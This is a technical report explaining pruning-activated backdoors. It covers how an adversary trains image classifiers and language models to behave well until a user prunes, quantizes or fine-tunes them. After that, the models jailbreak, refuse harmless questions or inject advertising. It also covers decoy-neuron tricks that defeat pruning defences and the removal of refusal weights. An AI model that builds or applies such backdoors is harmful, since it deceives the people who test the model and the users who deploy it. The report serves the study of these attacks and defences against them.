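# Pruning-activated backdoors: malicious behaviour that appears once a model's weights are removed

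## Backdoors, pruning and shared models

A pruning-activated backdoor is malicious behaviour that an adversary hides in a neural network so that it appears only after someone prunes the network. Pruning sets a chosen share of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero. It reduces the computing power needed to run a model, and anyone who has downloaded the model can do it. An adversary can therefore publish a model that behaves well until a user prunes it. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, built such backdoors into image classifiers. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, did the same with large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots.

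### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts out another list, such as a probability for each label the photograph might deserve. The calculation runs through a stack of layers. A linear layer computes

$$y = Wx + b$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers coming in, $y$ the list going out, $W$ a rectangular table of weights and $b$ a list of constants, the biases. Each row of $W$ serves one output, which engineers call a neuron or unit. To get that output, the computer multiplies every input by its weight in the row, adds up the products and adds the bias.

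A weight sets how strongly one input affects one output. Pruning relies on some weights affecting the output much less than others. For example, if a neuron has no bias, weights of 0.9, −0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, and inputs that all equal 1, its output is 1.48. Setting the second weight to zero changes the output to 1.50, which hardly matters, but setting the first to zero instead changes it to 0.58, which may matter a good deal.

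After each layer the network applies an activation function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without this step, any stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, and the network could learn only the simplest relationships (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*). The same paper describes convolutional layers, which image networks use because even a small colour photograph has over 150,000 input numbers, and a full table of weights for all of them would be enormous. A convolutional layer instead slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the picture and does the same multiplication and addition at every position. One filter may respond to a vertical edge and another to a corner, and a layer typically holds dozens of filters.

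Training sets a network's weights. A computer runs batches of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process many times. Fine-tuning continues this process on a network someone has already trained, using a new and usually much smaller set of examples. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) contrasts weeks of training on many processors with a few hours of fine-tuning on one. A developer can also fine-tune only some of the weights and freeze the rest. In image networks, for example, developers commonly retrain the last few layers and freeze the convolutional ones.

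Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. The file does not record which examples produced which weight, or what the person who chose the examples intended.

### Backdoors and input triggers

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of animals correctly, except that it labels any photograph with a small white square in one corner "dog". The classifier has a backdoor, and the white square is its input trigger, a pattern in the input that sets off behaviour an adversary chose in advance. Tests on ordinary photographs won't reveal the backdoor, because those photographs don't contain the trigger.

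Gu and colleagues first worked this out for neural networks, and they stated the adversary's two aims precisely. Write $F_{\text{adv}}$ for the backdoored network, $D_{\text{valid}}$ for the examples on which the user checks it, and $a^*$ for the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The first aim is that the network passes the check:

$$\text{accuracy}(F_{\text{adv}}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*$$

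The second aim is for the network to answer every input containing the trigger differently from how an honestly trained network would. The two aims hardly conflict, because the user's examples do not contain the trigger.

Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies the label they wanted and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In one set of experiments, the network classified handwritten digits and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data. On images with the bright pixel, it failed to give the adversary's label at most 0.09% of the time.

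The researchers then moved from digits, a toy problem, to road signs. One trigger was a yellow square about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored network read more than 90% of stop signs with this trigger as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

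A backdoor can survive when a user fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean model dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor's effect was weaker than in the original network. The test favoured the adversary because the convolutional layers, which contained the units that responded to the trigger, were frozen during retraining.

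In language models the trigger is usually a piece of text. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects examples that include a meaningless word at the start of a film review, a whole innocuous sentence, a particular grammatical construction, and a request written in mock-Elizabethan English. The last few are hard to spot because they don't look out of place. Like the white square, all of these triggers have to reach the model's input.

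### What pruning removes

Large models are expensive to run. A language model with seven billion weights needs 14 gigabytes just to store them at 16 bits each, and Tasou and colleagues note that by late 2025 the largest publicly known models were approaching or passing a trillion weights. They expect running a model to cost more overall than training it, because training happens once but the model runs every time someone uses it. A large model may not fit at all on a phone, or on the hardware of a company with one modest graphics processor (GPU).

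Pruning works because many weights contribute little. The share of weights it sets to zero is called sparsity. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that cut the number of weights in a network nearly thirteenfold with no loss of accuracy. Zeros save memory or computation only if the computer avoids storing them or multiplying by them, and whether it can do so efficiently depends on where they fall.

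Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are least useful. It harms the model less than other kinds of pruning because it puts no condition on the pattern of removed weights. It is also the hardest kind to turn into faster computation, because the computer has to store the positions of the scattered weights that remain, and modern processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Mishra and colleagues report that even with 95% of the weights removed, a model often runs barely faster and sometimes runs slower.

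Structured pruning removes whole filters, neurons or larger blocks. This leaves a smaller network with no gaps among its weights, so any processor can run it faster. It also lowers accuracy, because a filter that is mostly useless may still contain a few weights that matter. Mishra and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for which removing whole channels can double the speed but reduce accuracy by close to 1.5%.

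NVIDIA, the chip maker where Mishra and colleagues work, designed 2:4 sparsity as a compromise between accuracy and speed. In every group of four consecutive weights, at least two must be zero. The method still removes individual weights, so accuracy suffers less than when whole filters are removed, but the pattern is regular enough for hardware to exploit. The chip stores the two remaining values and a two-bit position for each. With 16-bit weights, each group takes 36 bits instead of 64, a saving of about 44%. Multiplication runs up to twice as fast, and large multiplications come close to that limit. *Samoyeds* (2025), a paper on speeding up sparse language models, lists AMD's MI300 series among the chips with similar circuits, and PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, among the software that supports the format.

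Under the rule of two in four, whether a weight survives depends on the other three weights in its group. If a user keeps the two largest weights in each group, pruning removes the 0.7 from a group of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.01, but keeps the 0.04 in a group of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Unstructured pruning at the same overall sparsity could easily keep the 0.7 and remove the 0.04.

Pruning methods also differ in whether the model is retrained afterwards. Mishra and colleagues recommend repeating the entire training run after pruning, with the removed weights held at zero, so that the remaining weights can compensate. A company that trained the model itself can do this, but someone who has downloaded a large language model generally has neither the data nor the computing power. Egashira and colleagues point out that unstructured pruning suits such users because it usually doesn't require retraining.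 A common target for unstructured pruning is to remove half the weights.

### Calibration data

A pruning method gives each weight a pruning score and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the weight's size, but a small weight can still have a large effect if its input is large. In the four-weight neuron above, the second weight was −0.02 and looked dispensable. If its input is usually around 100, however, it contributes about −2 to the output, a larger effect than the 0.9 weight has with an input of 1.

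The weights file doesn't show how large the inputs to a given layer tend to be, so the pruning software has to run samples, called calibration data, through the model. It records the numbers that arrive at each layer and calculates the pruning scores from those numbers and the weights. The samples don't need labels, and there need not be many. Egashira and colleagues used 512 passages of text from either C4, a large collection of web pages, or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

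Different samples can produce slightly different scores, so two users who prune the same model to the same sparsity may remove somewhat different weights. An adversary who publishes a model does not know which samples a given user will choose.

### From the hub to the user's machine

Tian and colleagues describe how an image classifier might get from its developer to a working application. The developer trains the model and uploads it to a public hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can share or download models. The hub's operators test the model for backdoors, find none and list it. A second developer downloads it to use on a phone, but it is too large, so she prunes it. She checks that the pruned model is still accurate, then puts it in her application. She runs no security tests of her own, either because she trusts the hub's or because she doesn't know how.

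Although every party here has behaved reasonably, nobody has checked for backdoors in the model that the application uses. The hub's operators examined the model before it was pruned, and the second developer tested the pruned version only for accuracy. Gu and colleagues had already shown that accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor.

The testing step in this scenario is partly an assumption. Tian and colleagues conceded in 2021 that backdoor tests by model repositories were "not commonplace", but they assumed such tests because they expected repositories to adopt them as more people shared models. If a repository runs no tests, an adversary hardly needs a backdoor that stays dormant until pruning. A careful user may still test a downloaded model before pruning it, however, and that test can miss the dormant backdoor in the same way.

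Quantization, another common way to shrink a model, stores each weight with fewer bits and can also activate a backdoor. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) describe a "validation-deployment gap", in which a model is evaluated at full precision and then quantized without being evaluated again. They trained translation models that showed no measured confusion of friend and foe in military messages at full precision, but swapped the two in up to 85.02% of cases after quantization. The messages were synthetic, and they do not claim that real military procedures leave out the second evaluation.

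Compression can change a model's behaviour even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning mostly harms performance on a small subset of examples, with little effect on overall accuracy. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) builds on that work and adds that pruning and quantization can amplify biases a model already has. So when a user notices that a pruned model behaves oddly on certain inputs, the cause will often be ordinary compression damage.

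### Time of check and time of use

Computer security researchers call this kind of gap a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. It arises when a program checks a property of an object and then acts as though the property still holds when it no longer does. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the idea to studies of operating systems from 1976 and 1978.

Their standard example is a program that has full control of a computer and saves data to a file for an ordinary user. The program first checks that the user has permission to change the file, then opens it by name and writes to it. Between the two steps, the user deletes the file and makes its name refer to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file, which the user could not change directly. The permission check was correct when the program made it, but it applied to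 the deleted file.

Bishop and Dilger say that an adversary can exploit such a flaw only if two conditions hold: there is an interval between the check and the use, and the adversary can change what the check established during that interval. A model that someone tests and later prunes easily meets the first condition, with an interval of weeks or months rather than the fraction of a second in the file example. The second condition fits less well. The adversary doesn't have to act at just the right moment, as in the file example, but does all the work before the test and has no further part in the attack. The user later makes the change by pruning the model, deliberately and for good reasons.

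A user can detect whether someone swapped a model file during download by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the hub published. This check will not detect a pruning-activated backdoor, because the user receives exactly the file the hub tested.

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this flaw as *CWE-367*. The entry's recommendations include making sure that the resource checked is the same as the one used. For a pruned model, this amounts to Tian and colleagues' advice to test the model after compression, in the form in which it will run. A hub can test a model once for everyone who downloads it, but it cannot test in advance every pruned version users might make. Most of that work would fall to the users, including those who, like the second developer, do not know how to test for a backdoor.

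## What a pruning-activated backdoor is, and what it is not

A model contains a pruning-activated backdoor only if an adversary prepared it in advance to misbehave after someone else prunes it. Models can also misbehave after pruning without such a backdoor. Pruning can damage a clean model, and an attacker can prune his own copy of a model to make it less safe.

### The four conditions

Tian and colleagues defined the attack for image classifiers. Write $f$ for the unpruned model and $\hat{f}$ for the pruned one. Let $x$ be an image with the correct label $y$, let $x_{\text{tr}}$ be the same image with the input trigger added, and let $t$ be the label the adversary wants. The adversary aims for four conditions to hold for every image the classifier may meet:

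$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x) &= y && \text{(unpruned model, clean image)}\\
\hat{f}(x) &= y && \text{(pruned model, clean image)}\\
f(x_{\text{tr}}) &= y && \text{(unpruned model, image with trigger)}\\
\hat{f}(x_{\text{tr}}) &= t && \text{(pruned model, image with trigger)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Take the animal classifier whose trigger is a white square and whose target label is "dog". It should label a photograph of a cat "cat" both before and after pruning. If the photograph has a white square in the corner, the unpruned classifier should still answer "cat", but the pruned one should answer "dog".

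A model that meets the conditions on clean images passes accuracy checks both before and after pruning. The condition on $f(x_{\text{tr}})$ separates this attack from an ordinary backdoor. Gu and colleagues' road-sign network doesn't meet this condition, because its backdoor was active from the start. If a model does meet it, a tester who knew the trigger could add it to any number of images and still find nothing wrong with the model before pruning.

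Classifiers mislabel some photographs, so researchers report how often each condition holds in experiments. The conditions cover only the labels a model gives, but a detection method may examine something else, such as the size of the smallest patch that changes the label of many images. Tian and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the unpruned model also passes the tester's backdoor detection.

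### Pruning as the only trigger

Egashira and colleagues built language models that need no input trigger and misbehave on ordinary requests once someone has pruned them. They made three kinds. In the jailbreak scenario, the pruned model answers harmful requests that the base model would refuse. In the over-refusal scenario, it refuses harmless questions, citing safety. In the content-injection scenario, it includes a word chosen by the adversary in its answers.

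Write $R$ for the attack success rate, $M_0$ for the base model, $M$ for the model the adversary releases and $P(M)$ for that model after pruning. Egashira and colleagues call the attack successful if $M$ is about as capable as other models of its kind and

$$R(M) \approx R(M_0), \qquad R(P(M)) > R(M)$$

The unpruned model's attack success rate only has to be close to the base model's, not zero, because base models sometimes answer harmful requests too. In the jailbreak scenario, an adversary could keep $R(M)$ low by making the unpruned model refuse nearly everything, but users would soon notice. The researchers found that their unpruned models refused harmless questions about as often as the base models did.

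A backdoor usually has an input trigger. The term applies more loosely here, because the adversary still chose the event that sets off the behaviour, but that event is pruning. If the backdoor also needs an input trigger, the adversary has to find an application that runs the pruned model and then feed it the trigger. Tian and colleagues did not study this step, but they suggest that an adversary might track the developers who obtain the model or scan app stores for products that use it. When pruning is the only trigger, the adversary needs no access to anyone's inputs, and the behaviour affects every user of the pruned model.

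The behaviour is also easier to find because it needs no secret input. Anyone can send the pruned model a list of harmful requests and see whether it answers them. To find Tian and colleagues' backdoor in a pruned classifier, they would need the trigger or a way to reconstruct it. Over-refusal also fails the condition that the pruned model be right on clean inputs, since refusing a harmless question is a wrong answer. An adversary who chooses this behaviour relies on users not checking, or on some of them blaming the pruning.

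### What the adversary controls and knows

The adversary controls the model completely before release. In Tian and colleagues' threat model, the adversary trains the classifier and can change any part of that process. In Egashira and colleagues' threat model, the adversary starts with a trained language model and can read and fine-tune all its weights before publishing it. This adversary may be the original developer or someone who uploads an altered copy to a public hub.

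After release, the adversary has no control over how the user prunes the model, which she does on her own machine with software and settings she chooses. The user is the victim, unlike in an ordinary jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and can keep rewording a request until the model complies. She prunes only once or a few times, and the adversary cannot see her settings or repair a backdoor that fails to activate. The backdoor must therefore be built to activate under whatever settings she is likely to choose, so how well the adversary can guess those settings is an important part of the threat model.

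Tian and colleagues assume that the adversary knows which automatic pruning tool the user will run and which pruning method it applies within a layer. The tool takes a target sparsity for the whole network and works out how heavily to prune each layer. In some experiments the adversary also knows the exact overall sparsity. The researchers justify this with the example of a user who has to fit the model into a secure area of memory of a known size, such as 128 megabytes, so that anyone can work out how much she must remove. In other experiments the adversary knows only a plausible range for the sparsity, and they report that the attack works nearly as well.

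They also assume that the user gives the tool sample images similar to the training images, and that she doesn't fine-tune the model after pruning, because the full training data are private. They tried a few cases in which the user's pruning method differed from the one the adversary expected. They found the attack still very effective, but left a thorough study for later.

Egashira and colleagues assume an adversary who knows less. The user prunes with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which offers magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. All three methods are public, so the adversary can test them before release, but does not know which one the user will pick, what sparsity she will set or which calibration data she will use. The released model therefore has to become malicious under any of the three methods. The threat model depends on many people pruning downloaded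 models this way, but does not establish whether they do.

### Honest models that become less safe

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and publishes it in good faith. The released model is the base model, so $R(M)$ equals $R(M_0)$. A user then prunes the chatbot and it refuses less often, so $R(P(M))$ is higher than $R(M)$. The chatbot meets both of Egashira and colleagues' criteria, although there is no adversary.

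One way to exclude this case is to prune the base model as well, with the same settings, and require that

$$R(P(M)) \gg R(P(M_0))$$

For a model without a backdoor, the two sides are equal. For a backdoored model, the difference between them is the misbehaviour that ordinary pruning damage does not explain. This comparison requires a trustworthy base model, which a user doesn't have if the adversary is the original developer. In that case, the kind of behaviour may be a better clue. Accidental damage is unlikely to make a model mention the same brand in answer after answer, but it could easily cause a loss of refusals.

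Pruning can make a model more or less safe, depending on which weights are removed. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) pruned Llama2-7B-chat, a language model trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. When they removed weights at random, the model became noticeably less safe, and its average accuracy on six language tests fell below 50% after they removed 10% of the weights. When they instead removed the weights that mattered least to its refusals, accuracy stayed much higher and the model became slightly harder to jailbreak. Ordinary pruning software usually scores the importance of weights using general text, which contains few harmful requests, so it may underrate weights that matter mainly for refusing them.

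Behavioural tests cannot establish intent. A careless developer might produce a model that is safe before pruning and unsafe afterwards, and it could behave just like one built by a malicious developer. The definition includes an adversary because calling something a backdoor accuses someone of planting it, but a user faces much the same problem in both cases.

### Attackers who do the pruning themselves

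Wei and colleagues also did the opposite experiment and removed the weights on which refusals depend. They estimated how much each weight $W_{ij}$ matters to a kind of behaviour with the score

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\bigl|\,W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x)\,\bigr|$$

Here $D$ is a set of example requests and responses, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ measures how unlikely the model is to give the response in example $x$, and $\nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x)$ is how fast that measure changes with the weight. The product approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero. The researchers computed the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that scored in the top $q\%$ for refusals but not in the top $p\%$ for ordinary instructions.

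Removing the remaining set, less than 3% of all weights, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. When the researchers instead removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, without sparing those that ordinary instructions need, the model stopped refusing but its accuracy dropped to about 35%. They counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so some successes may be useless answers rather than harmful ones.

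None of this involves a backdoor. The developer hid nothing in the model, and the attacker chose which weights to remove because refusals depended on them. He knows what the pruning will do, and it changes only his own copy. If he uploads that copy, other people get a model that is already unsafe, and a tester can discover this without pruning it further.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against this attacker. The attacker runs harmful and harmless prompts through a published language model, identifies the internal units that respond differently to the two, and sets them to zero without retraining. The developer finds such units in advance and switches them off whenever the model trains on a harmful request, so the model has to learn to refuse with its remaining units. On harmless requests all units stay on, and the training keeps the model's answers close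 to those of the original.

Ying and colleagues tested ten models on 313 harmful prompts. The attack succeeded on 80 to 279 prompts with the original models and on 1 to 44 with the defended ones, even though the attacker searched each defended model for new units to remove. The defence mostly preserved performance on ordinary tests, but Gemma-7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from about 33% to 26%.

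This defence works only if the developer wants the model to remain safe. An adversary who plants a pruning-activated backdoor trains the model and would leave the defence out. Ying and colleagues train a model with some units missing so that it still refuses after those units are removed. An adversary can similarly train a model with some weights missing so that malicious behaviour survives pruning.

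### A backdoor that dropout activates

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Software normally disables dropout after training. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, used it to build a backdoor with no input trigger. They picked a target neuron near the end of an image classifier. In some batches of training images, they switched off exactly that neuron and replaced the correct labels with the adversary's label. The network learned to give that label whenever the neuron was off, and to work normally otherwise.

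The adversary then leaves dropout running at a very low rate while the classifier is in use. With a dropout rate $r$ and $N$ target neurons in one layer, the chance that all of them are off for a given query is $r^N$. For one neuron and a rate of 0.1%, the chance is one in a thousand, so an adversary who submits the same image 500 times should have about a 39% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. With 2,500 queries, the chance is about 92%. Salem and colleagues measured 46% and 92% on a standard set of small photographs. Their backdoored classifier was only about 0.2 percentage points less accurate than a clean one.

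This backdoor resembles a pruning-activated one because it depends on a missing part of the network. But dropout removes the neuron for only a single query, while pruning removes weights permanently. Nobody compresses the model, so the user runs the same classifier she tested, with dropout on both times. A tester could see the odd answers by repeating a query often enough.

If a user happened to prune the target neuron, the classifier would presumably give every image the adversary's label. Pruning would have triggered malicious behaviour, but the pruned model would not meet the condition that it classify clean images correctly, and an accuracy check would immediately reveal this.

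### Pruning as a defence

Researchers have also used pruning to remove backdoors. The idea comes from Gu and colleagues' finding that an input trigger activates neurons that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean examples through backdoored networks, recorded each neuron's average activation, and removed the least active neurons from the last convolutional layer one by one until accuracy began to fall. Allowing accuracy to fall by about 4%, they cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% in a network for recognising faces, from 77% to 13% in one for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% in one for road signs.

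They then showed that an adversary could get around this defence by removing the inactive neurons first, training the backdoor into the smaller network, and then putting the removed neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes the network removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor untouched. In the face-recognition network, the backdoor weakened only after pruning had reduced accuracy to below 23%.

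Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware backdoor already works in the unpruned model, with a success rate of 99.8% for faces, so it fails the condition on $f(x_{\text{tr}})$ and is not pruning-activated. The two kinds of backdoor are easy to confuse because in both cases the adversary puts malicious behaviour where pruning will not remove it.

They proposed fine-pruning, in which the defender prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean examples. Fine-tuning alone often fails because clean examples do not activate the neurons that carry an ordinary backdoor, and training hardly changes inactive neurons. The speech backdoor still succeeded 44% of the time after fine-tuning alone, but only 2% of the time after fine-pruning. Fine-tuning can work against a pruning-aware backdoor because that backdoor shares its neurons with normal behaviour. Fine-pruning reduced accuracy by at most 0.2%. It was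 least effective on road signs, where 29% of ordinary attacks and 37% of pruning-aware ones still succeeded, although that test counted any wrong label as a success.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method, designed for language models, in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They search for words that act like triggers, identify the neurons through which those words change the model's behaviour, and remove about 0.1% of all neurons. They report that this lowered attack success rates by more than 95% in relative terms across six models, which kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

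These defences assume that the backdoor is active before pruning. If it is dormant, a suspicious user could prune a model to clean it and activate the backdoor instead. The risk depends on how closely the weights she removes match those the adversary expected her to remove. Liu and colleagues rank neurons by their activity in one layer. Tian and colleagues' attack is designed for a tool that prunes the whole network and removes the filters with the smallest weights, so the two methods may remove quite different parts. The fine-tuning step might also weaken a backdoor that pruning had just activated, and Tian and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their threat model.

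Removing 0.1% of a language model's neurons seems less likely to activate a dormant backdoor, since nearly all the weights remain. It also seems unlikely to remove one, because a search of the unpruned model would find no working trigger.

### Quantization

Tian and colleagues also built backdoors that quantization activates. An 8-bit quantizer replaces each weight $X$ with a whole number,

$$Q(X; s, z) = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{s}\right) + z$$

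where $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values that the quantized model can represent and $z$ is a fixed offset. A weight of $1.49s$ rounds down to one step, and a weight of $1.51s$ rounds up to two. The original weights are almost the same, but after quantization they differ by a full step. An adversary can use such rounding errors, each too small to matter by itself, so that together they produce the malicious behaviour. Pruning leaves most methods' surviving weights as they were and removes the rest completely, whereas quantization changes nearly every weight a little.

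Tian and colleagues trained the backdoor by quantizing the weights at each training step and optimising the full-precision and quantized versions together. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so training receives no signal about which way to move the weight. They used the standard workaround of calculating the direction of the update as if rounding left the number unchanged.

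Across three network designs and two image datasets, the average attack success rate after quantization ranged from 73.9% to 99.9%. Before quantization, the same models correctly labelled at least 91% of images containing the trigger. Results were uneven for one design, which averaged 80.0% with a spread of 37 points. A user's quantizer sets some of its values from calibration images. The researchers designed the attack not to depend on these images, but using ones very different from the training data reduced the lowest average to 56.5%.

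### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change every weight, and the user does it with her own data, so an adversary cannot calculate the resulting model in advance. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues therefore simulated the user's fine-tuning during their own training. They repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of the model, measured whether the copy misbehaved, and adjusted the original so that later copies would misbehave more. At the same time, they trained the original to stay capable and harmless. Fine-tuning alone activates the backdoor, which can make the model insert unsolicited advertising, refuse requests or become easy to jailbreak. They report that the attack works across different datasets, numbers of training steps and other choices a user might make.

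Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, take a similar approach but emphasise that the adversary need not know the user's task. They simulate fine-tuning on substitute data and optimise the model and a trigger together, so that the backdoor has little effect before fine-tuning and a strong one after it. In both papers, fine-tuning on clean data activates the backdoor, though earlier researchers had mostly regarded it as a defence. Pruning, likewise, can defend against some backdoors and activate others.

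### Visual-token compression

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, turns each image into many visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small part of the image. Many of these tokens add little, so a user can save computing power by discarding most of them. Engineers often call this token pruning, although it doesn't change the model's weights. A backdoor activated by token pruning is therefore not a pruning-activated backdoor in this report's sense, though the two are related.

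Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, built such a backdoor and named it StripWake. Their main model produces 576 tokens per image, of which the trigger alters 29. If a compressor scores the tokens and keeps the best $k$ out of $N$, the trigger's share of what the model sees changes from

$$\frac{|T|}{N} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{|T \cap \Omega|}{k}$$

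where $T$ is the set of tokens with the trigger and $\Omega$ the set the compressor keeps. Compressors tend to keep the tokens that stand out, and the trigger stands out. In one image, the trigger drew 15% of the model's attention to the picture when all tokens were present and 59% when only 64 remained. Zhang and colleagues call this context stripping, since the compressor takes away the surroundings that had diluted the trigger.

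Their conditions for success follow the same pattern as Tian and colleagues', with compression in place of pruning. The model must describe clean images correctly with and without compression, ignore the trigger when it has all the tokens, and output the adversary's text when it has only some of them. They also want this to hold for every compressor a user might plausibly choose, so they trained the model on many randomly varied ways of selecting tokens.

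For comparison, they adapted Tian and colleagues' method to token compression. They could not reuse the attack itself, which alters weights in anticipation of weight pruning, but they kept its principle of training the model to produce the adversary's output only when compression is applied. They trained the backdoor with a single compressor, which keeps the 64 tokens that receive the most attention in the image-processing part of the model. The table gives the attack success rates on a set of questions about images.

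| Tokens the model receives | Adapted backdoor | StripWake |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1.97% | 0.73% |
| Encoder-attention pruning (used to train the adapted backdoor) | 91.02% | 94.53% |
| VisionZip | 89.06% | 94.66% |
| VisPruner | 91.41% | 97.79% |
| FlowCut | 92.19% | 97.01% |
| DivPrune | 48.05% | 98.70% |
| FastV | 39.06% | 99.35% |
| SparseVLM | 35.55% | 99.61% |

The adapted backdoor almost never activated when all tokens were present. It activated reliably under four of the seven compressors and less than half the time under the other three. On a second task, captioning, it succeeded on only 3.91% of images with SparseVLM.

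Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to when tokens are discarded. FastV and SparseVLM discard them inside the language model, after its first layers have processed them all, while the training compressor discards them before they reach the language model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DivPrune also discards tokens beforehand, and the backdoor activated only 48% of the time with it. Unlike the training compressor, DivPrune selects tokens that differ from one another instead of those that receive the most attention.

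The adapted backdoor also lacked other parts of StripWake's training, so the table alone doesn't show that the single compressor was at fault. An experiment on captions makes that explanation more likely. When Zhang and colleagues stopped randomly varying the compressor during StripWake's training and changed nothing else, its average success rate under FastV and SparseVLM fell from 99.74% to 33.14%.

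## Which weights pruning removes, and how well this can be predicted

An adversary who plants a pruning-activated backdoor must guess before releasing the model which weights a user will prune. In Egashira and colleagues' attack on language models, the adversary first trains malicious behaviour into weights expected to survive pruning (injection), then trains weights expected to be removed so that they cancel that behaviour (repair). If pruning leaves the repaired weights in place, the model continues to behave well and the attack fails. If pruning removes too many of the injected weights, the malicious behaviour may disappear.

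The adversary can run the same public pruning software in advance to predict which weights the user will remove. The prediction may be wrong because the user may choose different settings, and because the adversary's own training changes the weights before the user prunes them.

### Scoring and thresholding

Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT all prune a model one linear layer at a time. They score every weight in the layer, then remove the lowest-scoring share of each group of weights.

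The group within which weights are compared can matter as much as the score. For example, a layer might have two rows of weights, (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), scored by size. At 50% sparsity, comparing weights across the whole layer removes the entire second row. Comparing them within each row removes 0.7 and 0.6 from the first row and 0.2 and 0.1 from the second, so only 0.2 and 0.1 are removed either way.

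### Magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its size and ignores its sign:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$. In vLLM, the comparison covers the whole layer. The method needs no calibration data, so anyone with the weights file can work out exactly which weights it would remove at a given sparsity.

Magnitude pruning works poorly on large language models. Smaller image networks usually tolerate 50% sparsity or more, but Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found in *SparseGPT* that OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, kept its accuracy only up to about 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. For this reason, Egashira and colleagues tested their attack against magnitude pruning only at 20% sparsity. At 50%, even a clean copy of Qwen2.5-7B, one of their five main models, scored zero on tests of programming and school mathematics,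 so few users would want a model pruned that far.

### Wanda

Magnitude pruning fails partly because it ignores the inputs, which vary widely in size in large language models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that once a model has around six billion weights, a few of the numbers passing between its layers become about 100 times larger than the rest. The model's predictions depend heavily on these larger numbers.

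Their method, Wanda (short for "weights and activations"), multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

The norm of input $j$, written $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over all tokens in the calibration data. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which the model splits text. An input with the values 3, 0 and −4 over three tokens has a norm of 5.

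Wanda compares scores within each row of a weight matrix, so every output loses the same share of its incoming weights. Sun and colleagues found that comparing within rows consistently worked better for language models than comparing across the whole layer, even with plain magnitude as the score. They saw no such advantage in image classifiers.

The 7-billion-weight LLaMA model averaged 60.0% on seven language tests before pruning. At 50% sparsity, it averaged 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. Wanda does not change the weights it keeps, which helps an adversary because the injected weights that survive still have the values set in training.

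### SparseGPT

SparseGPT removes weights, then adjusts some of the remaining ones to compensate. It scores each weight by estimating how much damage removing it would cause even after the best possible adjustment.

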